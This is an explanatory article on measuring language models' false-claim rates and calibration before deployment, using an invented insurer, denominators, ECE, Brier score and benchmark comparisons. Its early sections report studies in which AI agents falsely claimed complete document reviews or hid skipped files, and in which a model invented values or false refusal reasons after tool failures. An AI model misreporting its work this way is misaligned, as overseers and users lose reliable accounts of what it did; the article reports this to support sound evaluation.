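# Measuring how often a language model makes false claims, and how overconfident it is, on your own tasks before deployment

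## What false-claim rates and calibration measure

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It writes false sentences as fluently as true ones, and readers can seldom tell them apart from the prose alone. Researchers and journalists usually call the false ones "hallucinations". That word covers several different faults, so a safer term is "false claim", meaning a statement of fact in a model's output that is wrong. Before deploying a model, an organisation needs to measure its false-claim rate and its calibration. The false-claim rate is the share of claims, or of responses, that are false. Calibration is how closely the model's confidence in its answers matches the share of them that are right.

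Developers publish many accuracy figures but much less about calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, reviewed the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. The published accuracy figures measure performance on the developers' test questions, which differ from the questions a buyer will ask.

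Consider an invented insurance company that wants one model to do three jobs. The model would answer customers' questions about their policies, working from the policy documents. It would summarise claim files, the bundles of forms, letters and repair estimates that pile up behind each request for payment. And it would judge whether disputed claims are covered: a customer insists that the policy pays for a burst pipe, the company has said no, and the model reads the evidence and gives a verdict. Each job is a task type, meaning a class of requests alike enough in content, difficulty and cost of error to share one rate. A muddled answer about a renewal date costs an apology, while a wrong verdict on a house fire may cost a lawsuit. (To an insurer a "claim" is a customer's demand for payment. A "false claim" is something the model writes, and has nothing to do with fraud.)

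### Three kinds of error

Suppose the model tells a customer that the law gives her 30 days to cancel, when the law gives her 14. That claim is false about the world. Suppose instead that the model summarizes an insurance claim file and dates the storm to the night of 3 March, though no document in the file gives a date. Even if weather records show that the date is right, the claim is unsupported, and it misleads a claims handler who reads the summary to learn what the file contains. A claim can also be supported but false. If the company's system holds last year's policy wording, the model can quote it faithfully and give the customer the wrong figure.

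Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, a set of tests for hallucination, argue that these faults should be kept separate. They use "factuality" to mean agreement with an outside authority on the facts, and "hallucination" to mean disagreement with what the model had access to, either the text in front of it or its training data. On their definitions, a model that repeats a mistake from its training data has not hallucinated. This distinction makes sense for a developer who wants to find out where training went wrong, but it is little use to the insurer, which cannot inspect the training data and whose customer gets a wrong answer either way. The insurer can check claims against the documents it supplied and against the facts, and it should record which check a claim failed.

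A model can also misreport its own work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models sets of documents or code to review, then compared each final report with the log of what the model had opened. Every set was small enough for the model to take in at once, and a file counted as touched if even one line unique to it reached the model. In 774 of 1,140 runs, the model still left at least one file untouched. In 409 of those 774 runs it claimed a complete review, and in another 213 it didn't mention the gap. The runs with a false claim of completeness missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of runs that touched every file.

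Checking the summary against the claim file would not catch this error, because every sentence about the burst pipe could be right even if "I reviewed all 40 documents" is false. The insurer has to keep the logs because only they show whether the model reviewed every document.

Policy questions carry a related risk, because answering them often means looking up a customer's record. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, made Gemini 2.5 Flash call a lookup tool that always returned something unusable. When they told the model to base its answer on the returned value, 14.10% of its 688 responses were dishonest by their definition, meaning that it either gave a value the record could not support or declined and gave a false reason. The rate was zero when the tool reported an error openly, and 45.3% when it reported success but returned the word "redacted"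 in place of the value. A tester who counts every refusal as harmless would miss false reasons like one of their examples, in which a model says it cannot access account balances even though it has a tool for that.

That 14.10% is a share of failed lookups only. If 2% of the insurer's lookups failed in these ways and the same rate applied, about 0.28% of all lookups would produce dishonest responses.

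### What to divide by

Give the insurer's model 1,000 policy questions. It answers 600 rightly and 250 wrongly, and it abstains on 150, which means that it declines to answer or says it does not know. Its false-claim rate is then any of these:

| Denominator | Sum | Rate | What the rate describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 250 / 1,000 | 25% | How many customers who ask get a wrong answer |
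| Attempted answers | 250 / 850 | 29.4% | How often an answer, once given, is wrong |
| Non-correct responses | 250 / 400 | 62.5% | How often the model answers wrongly, rather than abstaining, when it does not answer rightly |

All three denominators are in use. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* divides by all questions and lists abstentions separately. Bang and colleagues divide by attempted answers. The AA-Omniscience test divides by responses that were not correct, so The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* could report 57% accuracy and an 86% "hallucination rate" for the same model.

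The choice can make two very different models look alike. In the short-question test from HalluLens, GPT-4o was wrong on 45.15% of the questions it attempted and Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, on 48.37%. That looks close to a tie. But GPT-4o declined about 4% of the questions and the small Llama declined 83%. Divide by all questions instead, and GPT-4o was wrong on roughly 43% and Llama on 8%. (Llama was also right on only 9%, against 53% for GPT-4o, so nobody should rush out to buy it.)

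The choice of denominator can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a second supplier offers the insurer a model that gets 850 of the 1,000 questions right and 120 wrong, and abstains on 30. It is wrong on 12% of all questions and 12.4% of attempted answers, less than half the first model's rates. But wrong answers make up 80% of its 150 non-correct responses, against 62.5% for the first model. This third rate measures how often a model guesses wrong instead of abstaining when it fails to answer correctly, but ignores how rarely it fails. For a customer-facing service, the rate over all questions comes closest to measuring harm. It needs to be reported with the abstention rate, because a model that declines every question would have a false-claim rate of zero.

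The numerator needs the same care. In the file-review experiment, the 409 false claims of completeness are 35.9% of all runs, or 52.8% of the runs in which the model had missed a file. Including the 213 silent omissions raises these figures to 54.6% and 80.4%. All four figures are correct. Including omissions can make a larger difference for a single model. Grok-4.6 falsely claimed a complete review in 8 of 100 runs and did not mention that its review was incomplete in another 54.

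Sometimes the documentation has too little detail for readers to tell which fraction a false-claim rate is. In Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained that the documentation for GPT-6 Astra barely describes its internal hallucination benchmark and omits the number of test items.

### Per claim or per response

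A policy answer may contain one claim. A summary of a thick claim file may contain thirty, and then the rate per claim and the rate per response come apart. If each claim is false with probability p, independently of the others, a response with n claims contains at least one false claim with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 2% of claims are false and errors are independent, the chance that an answer contains at least one false claim is 2% for one claim, 18.3% for ten and 45.5% for thirty. But real errors tend to occur together. For example, a model that misreads one date in a file may get three sentences wrong. At the same per-claim rate, this leaves more responses without any false claims than the formula predicts. The insurer should therefore measure both the per-claim and per-response rates, because it can't calculate one from the other.

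Published figures show how loose the link is. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart that accompanied GPT-5, the o3 model has 12.7% of claims incorrect and 22.0% of responses with at least one major incorrect claim. For the thinking version of GPT-5 the two figures are 4.5% and 4.8%, almost the same. (The response count takes in only major errors, which pulls it down.)

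Longer responses can also offset an improvement in the accuracy of individual claims. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) compares that model with GPT-5.4 on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. Individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct, but responses contained an error only 3% less often, because GPT-5.5 makes more claims per response. By the formula, if the false share of claims falls from 2% to 1.54% but the average response grows from ten claims to thirteen, the share of responses with an error stays at 18.3%.

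Refusals complicate the comparison further, and a study of invented software packages gives the clearest example. Programmers install ready-made code by name from public registries. Models sometimes recommend names that do not exist, and an attacker can then publish malicious code under those names. These errors are easy to measure because anyone can look up whether a package exists. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, collected 199,840 responses to programming questions from five models. Across the models, 3.63% to 5.02% of the package names mentioned were invented, and 2.15% to 3.39% of responses contained at least one invented name.

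GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate per mention and the lowest per response. It refused 31.51% of the prompts, where Churilov counts empty or unusable answers as refusals. A refusal names no packages, so it does not affect the per-mention rate, but it lowers the per-response rate by adding to the denominator. Among responses that were not refusals, GPT-5.4-mini's rate is about 3.1%, third of the five models. Its rank therefore depends on the denominator, although its per-mention rate is statistically indistinguishable from those of two other models, and its per-response rate from that of Claude Haiku 4.5.

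The study also shows that checking errors can inflate the numerator. Earlier versions checked the names against old lists of packages and counted some correct code as invention, because the name a programmer types to use a package can differ from the name that installs it. When Churilov checked against the live registries and removed these cases, every model's rate fell by about a fifth. Package names are among the easiest facts to check. The insurer's reference answers on coverage will be less reliable, and errors in them will change its rates too.

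The natural unit differs across the three task types. Policy questions need a rate per response, calculated both over all questions and over attempted answers only. Summaries need a rate per claim, to compare models whose summaries differ in length, and a rate per response, because a handler acts on the whole summary. A coverage verdict is one claim that matters far more than the rest of the response, so the insurer should score it separately from the reasons.

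### Confidence and calibration

A false-claim rate measures how many answers are wrong, but not which ones. Confidence is used to judge which answers are likely to be wrong. It is the probability of being right that a model states or that a tester infers from its outputs. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense define a model as calibrated if, among the answers it gives with confidence p, a fraction p are correct. For example, if a calibrated model gives coverage verdicts with 80% confidence, about 80 in 100 of them should be right. Overconfidence is the amount by which average confidence exceeds accuracy.

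The confidence figure can come from token probabilities. A model builds its answer from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each a probability in light of everything before it. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer:

p(answer) = p(token 1) × p(token 2 | token 1) × p(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95, their product is 0.684. The product is very small for long answers, so testers often take its T-th root, where T is the number of tokens, which here gives 0.88. Either number applies only to one particular wording. "Covered", "yes, the policy pays" and "the exclusion does not apply" are the same answer to the customer, but the probability of that answer is split among them. Suppliers of commercial models also often restrict access to token probabilities.

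A tester can instead ask the model to state its confidence in each answer as a percentage. This works with any model and almost any task, but the percentages change with the wording of the request. Alternatively, the tester can infer confidence from the model's behaviour, such as hedging, expressions of doubt and refusals. Customers see this behaviour, but someone has to decide what percentage a phrase like "this is probably covered" stands for.

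The three sources can give different results. A model may have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated stated confidence, or the other way round, so a calibration result is hard to interpret unless the tester says which signal it used. The insurer's staff and customers see only text, so stated confidence and hedging are the signals to test first. If the supplier provides token probabilities, the insurer could still use them to send doubtful cases to a person.

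### The formulas

Suppose the insurer tests the model on 100 disputed claims whose right outcome it knows, and the model states only two levels of confidence.

| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Right | Share right | Confidence minus share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 45 | 75% | +15 points |
| 60% | 40 | 26 | 65% | −5 points |

Write pᵢ for the confidence of verdict i, and yᵢ for its outcome, 1 if right and 0 if wrong. With n verdicts,

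overconfidence = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)

The model's average confidence is 78% and its accuracy is 71%, so it is overconfident by 7 percentage points overall. This figure partly hides its errors, because the model is overconfident in its 90% verdicts but slightly underconfident in its 60% verdicts, and the two partly cancel.

Expected calibration error (ECE) stops the cancelling. It sorts the answers into groups Bₘ of similar confidence, takes the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size:

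ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / n) × |accuracy(Bₘ) − confidence(Bₘ)|

In the example, this is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11, or 11 percentage points. The example has only two stated confidence levels, so each level forms its own group. With real data, the tester has to choose the groups, and the result depends on that choice.

The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

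Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A right verdict at 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.81, so confident mistakes dominate the sum. The 100 verdicts score 0.218. The model would have scored better, at 0.206, if it had made no distinction between verdicts and given each one 71% confidence.

Stating a probability that is too high or too low also worsens the expected score. If an answer has a true probability q of being right and the model states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is zero only when p equals q. The second term does not depend on p and is largest when q is one half.

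The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The 100 verdicts score 0.56. AUROC measures ranking rather than calibration because it depends only on the order of the answers by confidence. Subtracting 20 points from every confidence figure leaves it unchanged.

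### Accuracy without calibration, and calibration without accuracy

Someone who guesses at random on four-option questions and states 25% confidence each time is right a quarter of the time and perfectly calibrated. Their expected Brier score is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses that guesser as a baseline. It put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models three times and asked for a confidence figure with each answer. Five models scored worse than the guesser, though several of them were reasonably accurate. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367, and nearly all its confidence figures were either near 25% or between 80% and 100%. The study counted refusals as random guesses at 25%, because leaving them out would have improved the scores of models that refuse the hard questions.

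ffrench-Constant and colleagues also stress that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 82.7%, was not the best calibrated, a title they give to Claude Opus 4.6. That is thin support for the point, since both models have a Brier score of 0.103 to three decimals. The Brier score is also an odd judge of the question, because accuracy feeds into it.

In the insurer's disputes, model A gets 90 of 100 verdicts right and states 100% confidence in all of them. Its ECE is 10 points and its Brier score is 0.10. Model B gets only 70 right, but it states 98% confidence on 50 verdicts, of which 49 are right, and 42% on the other 50, of which 21 are right. Its ECE is zero, but its Brier score is 0.13, which is worse than A's only because B is less accurate.

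Whether the insurer should prefer A or B depends on how much a wrong verdict costs. The insurer can use B to settle half the disputes with an error rate of 2% and pass the other half to staff. A settles all of them with an error rate of 10%, and nothing in its output shows which verdicts are wrong. Recalibrating A would not help the insurer find them. Subtracting 10 points from every confidence figure would reduce A's ECE to zero, but its AUROC would stay at 0.5 because every file would have the same 90% confidence.

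## Four views on how to learn a system's error rate

The figures for models A and B are made up. To get real ones, the insurer needs test cases, and evaluators disagree about where those should come from. Some would rely on published tests. Others would accept only a test built from the insurer's own work, and others only what happens after release. A fourth group thinks an average error rate is the wrong thing to look for.

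### Published tests are enough to choose a model

To pick a supplier, the insurer only needs to know which model is best, not how often that model will make false claims. If models rank in roughly the same order on a good published test as they would on insurance work, someone else has already done the measuring, probably with more questions and expert time than the insurer could pay for.

The number of questions matters a great deal when the models are close. Suppose that one model is wrong on 10% of all policy questions and another on 7%, and that the insurer puts 100 questions to each. The standard error of the difference between the two measured rates, which is the typical size of its sampling error, is

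√(0.10 × 0.90 / 100 + 0.07 × 0.93 / 100) ≈ 0.039

or 3.9 percentage points. The 95% interval, meaning the range of true differences compatible with the sample, then reaches about 7.7 points either side of whatever the insurer measures. A real gap of 3 points disappears in it. About one time in four, the worse model would tie or win. With 1,670 questions each, the interval would reach only 1.9 points either side. (These sums treat the two samples as independent. Asking both models the same questions usually helps somewhat.)

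*NitiBench+* (2026) is a test of that size for Thai law, with 1,670 questions across 17 legal domains. Developers can train a model on a published test, so *NitiBench+* keeps part of its test secret. It cites GSM1k, a private remake of a public arithmetic test, on which several families of models did up to 13% worse than on the original. The open and secret parts of *NitiBench+* ranked 13 models in almost the same order, with a rank correlation between 0.97 and 0.99, where 1 means an identical order. If a later model does much better on the open part than on the secret one, it was probably trained on the open part.

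Governments have taken up the idea of secret test data. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reported that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would grade models on exclusive data. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the programme starts with vision language models, which read images as well as text. Published tests also cover more than accuracy. For example, *AA-Omniscience* (2025) ranks models partly on how often they guess when they lack the answer. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, wrote that automated benchmarks increasingly support decisions to buy and deploy AI, especially where time or money is short.

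The agreement between the two parts of NitiBench+ supports this view less than it seems to. Its makers drew the parts to be alike, so the agreement shows that a held-back part can stand in for the open one, but not that a ranking on Thai law questions also holds for questions about burst pipes.

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) compares public and hidden scores for teams' AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps). For 20 teams on a planning track, the rank correlation between the two scores was 0.69, and hidden scores were 11.3 points lower on average. Many of these teams tied on the public score, which took only eight distinct values. For 13 entries on an execution track, the correlation was −0.13, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few entries. A buyer who relied on the public ranking would have chosen reasonably well for planning but no better than chance for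 execution.

### Only a test on your own tasks gives a rate you can act on

Once the insurer knows which model is best, it still has to decide whether to use it. If the best model on the market is wrong on 12% of policy questions, the insurer may prefer to keep its clerks. To decide, it needs to know the model's error rate as well as its ranking, and that rate depends on the insurer's own policy wording, customers and the documents it gives the model.

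NIST has built a framework on this view and released a draft for comment in August 2026, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2). TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. NIST argues that requirements and methods differ so much between AI applications that organisations need to tailor their measurements to their own goals. In a "TEVV-Athlon" assessment, an organisation runs a system through "Events" and "Tools" to produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts it wants to measure. For the insurer, an Event might be a run of 500 past policy questions, a Tool might be the checklist that staff use to score the answers, and a Block might be the false-claim rate.

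Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, names the four stages. Here is how the insurer might go through them:

| Stage | What the insurer might do |
|---|---|
| Articulate and organise | Write down the decision at stake, such as whether the model may answer policy questions without a clerk |
| Define and construct | Define a false claim, choose a denominator, and collect past questions with checked answers |
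| Apply and measure | Run the model and score what it writes |
| Synthesise and interrogate | Ask whether the results support the decision, and what the test left out |

The draft has no standard list of tests that every system must pass. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts it with "one-size-fits-all tests". Marks, a risk and compliance consultant, thinks the lack of a standard list is the draft's main virtue. He points to its discussion of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure can stop being a good one once people make it a target. A supplier that tunes its model to a well-known benchmark may raise the score without making the model better at the insurer's work. Tuning a model to a company's own test can have the same effect, and Marks warns managers against running evaluations mainly to get an acceptable score.

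NIST had already covered ready-made tests in another draft, AI 800-2, on automated benchmarks. In its January 2026 announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the agency describes benchmarks as a common tool that may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but that cannot meet every objective. According to Smith's summary, the draft recommends benchmarks for tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable over time, and less for tasks that are subjective or changing, or that have a person in the loop. It also advises evaluators to record whether a benchmark measures what they care about or only a proxy for it, and to avoid claims that go beyond the test.

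Of the insurer's jobs, answering questions about renewal dates fits that description best because the answers can be checked, at least until the policy wording changes. Summarising files fits less well because two good clerks would summarise the same file differently. Judging disputed claims fits worst because experienced staff can disagree about the right verdict, and a person would probably review the model's answer anyway.

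NAAIMES, a network of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, built on the AI 800-2 draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The network advises testers to imitate real use as far as is practical, including its prompt format, interaction style and task complexity. It also warns that deciding to automate scoring can push testers towards whatever is easy to score by machine.

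The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) applied NIST's draft guidance to language models that recommend houses to buyers, looking for racial bias. Its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which 17 other groups also signed, says the highest-stakes decisions came at the start, in defining what to measure and why. NFHA concluded that existing benchmarks could not detect the discrimination it was looking for. Its automated scoring also missed hallucinations and faulty prompts that staff found by reading the raw data, which they could do only because they had their own cases. The letter gives no counts, so the insurer can't use it to estimate how many errors to expect from automated scoring.

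Noise in a small test matters less here than it does for a ranking. If the insurer's model gets 10 of 100 policy questions wrong, the 95% interval for its true error rate runs from about 5.5% to 17.4%, which is far too wide to separate two good models. But if the insurer can tolerate a rate of only 2%, a hundred questions are enough to rule out this model. A published test with thousands of questions would give a much narrower interval, but for the error rate on someone else's questions.

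### Only measurement in live use counts

Even a large test from the insurer's own files contains only past questions, which customers usually asked a human clerk. Customers may treat a chatbot differently, for example by typing half a sentence, pasting in a whole letter from a lawyer, or asking whether a rival's policy is better. The test contains few questions like these, and nobody at the company knows how common they will be.

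The error rate can change with the mix of questions, even if the model stays the same. Suppose the model is wrong on 2% of simple questions and 15% of hard ones, and 80% of the test questions are simple. The measured rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 15% = 4.6%. If half of the live questions are hard, the rate rises to 8.5%.

The model may also change. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) criticises the draft for treating evaluation as a single event, with no guidance on how often to repeat it or what should prompt a new one. Developers update their models and companies change the software around them, so results from the day of release may not describe the system six months later. The tool used to measure errors can change too. NFHA used a language model to score other models' answers, and found that its whole evaluation would break if the supplier withdrew that model.

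NIST's report AI 800-4 (2026) calls monitoring after deployment necessary. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) criticises current practice more strongly, arguing that many organisations have policies that require testing and validation, but few can produce evidence about how a system performs where people actually use it. The paper proposes a framework called FRAME, which would base evaluation on real events and rely less on invented user personas and carefully curated test conditions.

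The insurer can't follow this view strictly, because it would have to release the model before learning anything about it, and its customers would suffer the consequences of any errors. Live answers also don't come with correct answers to check them against. A customer who is told she has 30 days to cancel, when she has only 14, has no reason to complain until she discovers the error on day 15.

A field test avoids some of this. The insurer could have the model draft replies to real customers for a month while clerks check each one before sending it. NIST tried field testing in a pilot called ARIA. In GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, the agency's Mark Przybocki says it can reveal effects "that are not known ahead of time". That is a good reason to include real users, but it isn't a reason to skip the earlier tests, which the ARIA pilot also included.

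### An average rate is the wrong target

Suppose two models each answer 900 policy questions and 100 requests about disputed claims, and each makes 50 errors. An error on a policy question costs $10 in apologies and staff time, while an error on a disputed claim costs $5,000. The first model makes all 50 errors on policy questions. The second makes 40 on policy questions and 10 on disputed claims. Both have a false-claim rate of 5%, but the first model's errors cost $500 and the second's cost $50,400.

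People who reject the average error rate as a target don't think splitting it by task type is enough. They want to know, for each answer, whether the model's confidence was high enough to justify the risk of being wrong. On this view, a model that abstains when it should may be more useful than one that knows more. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* makes a related argument that tests should penalise confident errors more than admissions of uncertainty.

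Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) explains why an average isn't enough even when all errors are equally harmful. The researchers had tested agents built on 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs. Two agents may both succeed 70% of the time, while one always fails on the same tasks and the other fails on different tasks in each run. If the insurer's model reliably goes wrong on flood exclusions, the company can send every flood dispute to staff. If the errors vary from run to run, the company can't make such a rule unless the model's confidence drops when it is about to make an error. The researchers found that most agents' confidence did not distinguish the tasks they would get right from the ones they would fail. The NIST draft did not cover asking a model for its confidence and comparing this with the results, and the researchers urged NIST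 to add it. They also proposed that testers say what kind of use a result supports, because an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person but not to work alone.

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, put a figure on the difference this makes. They gave 16 agent systems 750 cases from a clinical audit, in which the agent reads a patient's record and answers a question such as whether the patient's kidneys were injured after a scan. Each verdict came with a stated confidence. The method has three steps:

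1. Run the agent on representative cases and score the results.
2. Search for the cheapest rule on which verdicts to accept and which to send to a clinician, subject to a target for the reliability of the whole arrangement.
3. Freeze that rule and test it on cases that played no part in choosing it.

GPT-5.4 alone was right on 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%, which would be a tie on most leaderboards. But to qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of cases, while Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. On 1,000 disputed claims, a difference like that would mean the insurer's staff had to review 96 more files with GPT-5.4.

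The study's absolute figures warrant more caution than its comparison. If reviewers corrected every error they saw, sending them a random 13% of cases would raise accuracy from 72.5% to 76%. The study's much higher review rates depend on its assumptions about reviewers and the statistical margin it uses, and the rates would differ for another company.

This approach is also sensitive to mistakes in the answer key. When an agent is confident and right but the key is wrong, the tester records overconfidence. The Princeton researchers found such mistakes in τ-bench, a customer-service test, and predictability scores improved for almost every agent when they kept only verified tasks. An insurer that wants to act on an agent's confidence therefore has to check its reference verdicts more carefully than one that only wants a rough count of errors.

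### Which views can be combined

Most of these views conflict only in their strict forms, and most of the people and bodies above hold milder versions. Published tests can't be sufficient if only the insurer's own cases count, and neither source of evidence matters if only live use counts. NAAIMES suggests a "layered" approach that combines automated tests with other methods, and describes the tests as a useful baseline or screening tool alongside periodic human review. NFHA wants human review, field testing and monitoring after release in addition to benchmarks. In the ARIA pilot, NIST (2025) combined model tests with field tests and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

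The other views are about where the cases come from, so any of them can be combined with the objection to averages, which is about what to calculate. In practice, the objection requires the insurer's own cases more than any other view does. A rule such as "accept verdicts above 90% confidence" is only safe if the verdicts above 90% are mostly right on this company's disputes, which the company has to test. Chatrath and colleagues' method has this requirement built in, since it starts with representative cases of the buyer's own work.

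So the insurer could use published tests to cut twenty models to three, then measure false claims and calibration for those three on its own cases. It could use the results to decide which answers go to staff, and keep checking a sample of answers after release. Each step costs money, though, and the views still disagree about which steps are worth paying for. NIST lists some of the underlying issues as open research questions, including how far results on one task generalise to others and how well tests before deployment predict what happens afterwards. For the insurer, the disagreement comes down to six questions:

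- Does a model's false-claim rate on a published test, or at least its rank, carry over to a company's own tasks?
- Are more capable models also better calibrated, so that buying the strongest one solves both problems?
- How many of its own cases does a company have to check before the measured rate can support a decision?
- Can an automated judge count false claims accurately enough to replace most of the human checking?
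- How low must the rate be before release, and at what level of confidence should the model abstain or pass the case to a person?
- How long does a rate from before release stay true once users, documents and models begin to change?

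## Whether public benchmark rates predict the rate on your own tasks

An insurer looking for a published false-claim rate for each model on its list would probably start with *AA-Omniscience*. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, launched it in November 2025 and revised it in October 2026. The results show how often each model is right and how often it guesses wrong when it could have said it didn't know, which seem to be what the insurer needs. Whether those rates carry over to policy questions depends on how the test produces them.

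### How AA-Omniscience works

The original test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business; law; health; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from official documentation and other recognised sources, then narrowed or discarded the ambiguous ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many right answers, so the agent changed it to ask for a Privy Council case decided in 2020. To make sure the questions were hard enough, Artificial Analysis also tried them on models from several developers.

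The model under test gets the topic and the question, but no documents or search tool. Its instructions are to give only the answer, and to admit when it doesn't know, because that is better than being wrong. A second model grades the answer against a reference. One question is about the heating value of coal coke, for which the reference answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. An answer of "24.8" is graded correct, "25" partially correct and "28.0" incorrect. If the model replies that it isn't certain, the question is graded as not attempted.

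Write c, p, i and a for the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers. Then

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The net score runs from −100 to 100 and penalises a wrong answer as heavily as it rewards a right one. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth out of 36 at launch, because only three models scored above zero. The highest score was 4.8, by Claude 4.1 Opus.

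Scores have risen a lot since then. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79% at its highest effort setting. The difference between those figures means it answers about 12% of all questions wrongly. Those are out of the 21% it doesn't answer correctly, so its hallucination rate must be near 57%. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%, followed at 8% by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model that presumably abstains often.

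The October revision shows how much any such rate depends on the choice of questions. Artificial Analysis halved the test to 3,000 questions. It dropped the ones that had become too easy to distinguish between models, along with the 600 it had already published, then added new ones and fixed others that were ambiguous or wrong. Most models' scores fell, though the models had not got worse. For example, a model that got 720 of 6,000 questions wrong would have an error rate of 12%. Removing 2,000 questions that it got right would raise the rate to 18% (720 of 4,000). The insurer's customers will ask many easy questions that a benchmark's makers would remove.

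The top-ranked model can also change with the subject. At launch, *AA-Omniscience* ranked Claude 4.1 Opus first in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast came sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. Newer models have since overtaken all of these in the overall ranking, but the order at launch differed between subjects even though the test used the same instructions and the same kind of question throughout. The insurer's questions involve both law and business, and they are very different from a request for the name of a Privy Council case.

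### What the match between public and private questions shows

Like the makers of *NitiBench+*, Artificial Analysis keeps some of its questions private. When it launched the revised test, it compared 86 models' net scores on the public and private questions. Artificial Analysis reports a correlation of 0.991, with public scores 0.2 points lower on average. If models had memorised the published answers, they should have done better on the public questions, and they didn't. (The 0.2 matters more here than the 0.991. If memorising had added ten points to every model's public score, the correlation would be exactly the same.)

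This is only modest evidence, even against memorised answers. Artificial Analysis had just removed the 600 questions already in circulation, so developers presumably had little time to train on the replacements. The same comparison a year from now will provide stronger evidence. In the original version, Artificial Analysis also chose the public questions so that models' results on them would match their results on the full set, which accounts for some of the agreement.

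The correlation gives no evidence about whether the results carry over to other work, because both sets contain the same kind of question, as in *NitiBench+*.

### How far the rate moves between kinds of question

*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested four models on 50 questions from each of three older benchmarks. The models were wrong on 2.5% of answers to ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice school science questions. They were wrong on 74% of answers to Natural Questions, which uses real Google searches, and 93% of answers to TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The average of the three rates, 56.5%, is at least 17 percentage points from each of them.

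The insurer shouldn't expect a spread that wide. All four models are tiny, with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), and the leading models are far larger. Picking an answer from a list is easier than answering freely, and TruthfulQA uses questions designed to mislead people and models. The 2.5% rate (5 wrong answers out of 200) also looks too good for models this small, and lenient scoring may explain part of it. But even without the multiple-choice test, the rates on the other two tests differ by 19 points.

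So the insurer can rely on a published rate only if the benchmark's questions are very similar to its own, and it has no good way to tell whether they are without testing the model on its own questions.

### Whether the ranking holds

A benchmark that gives the wrong rates can still help a buyer choose between models if it ranks them correctly. Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026), in *SSP-Bench*, tested this by comparing models' hallucination scores on an existing leaderboard, aiXamine, with their scores on new questions that the researchers had generated from Wikipedia pages. Of 190 pairs of models, 77.9% kept the same order, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The top four (GPT-5, Gemini 3, Claude 4.5 and GPT-4o) kept their ranks. The average model moved 3.5 places, and the largest move was nine.

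Some of that movement is noise. Deniz and colleagues generated their new exam three times, and the resulting rankings agreed with each other on roughly 87% of pairs. We can hardly expect an older test to do better than that, so 77.9% is closer to the realistic maximum than it looks.

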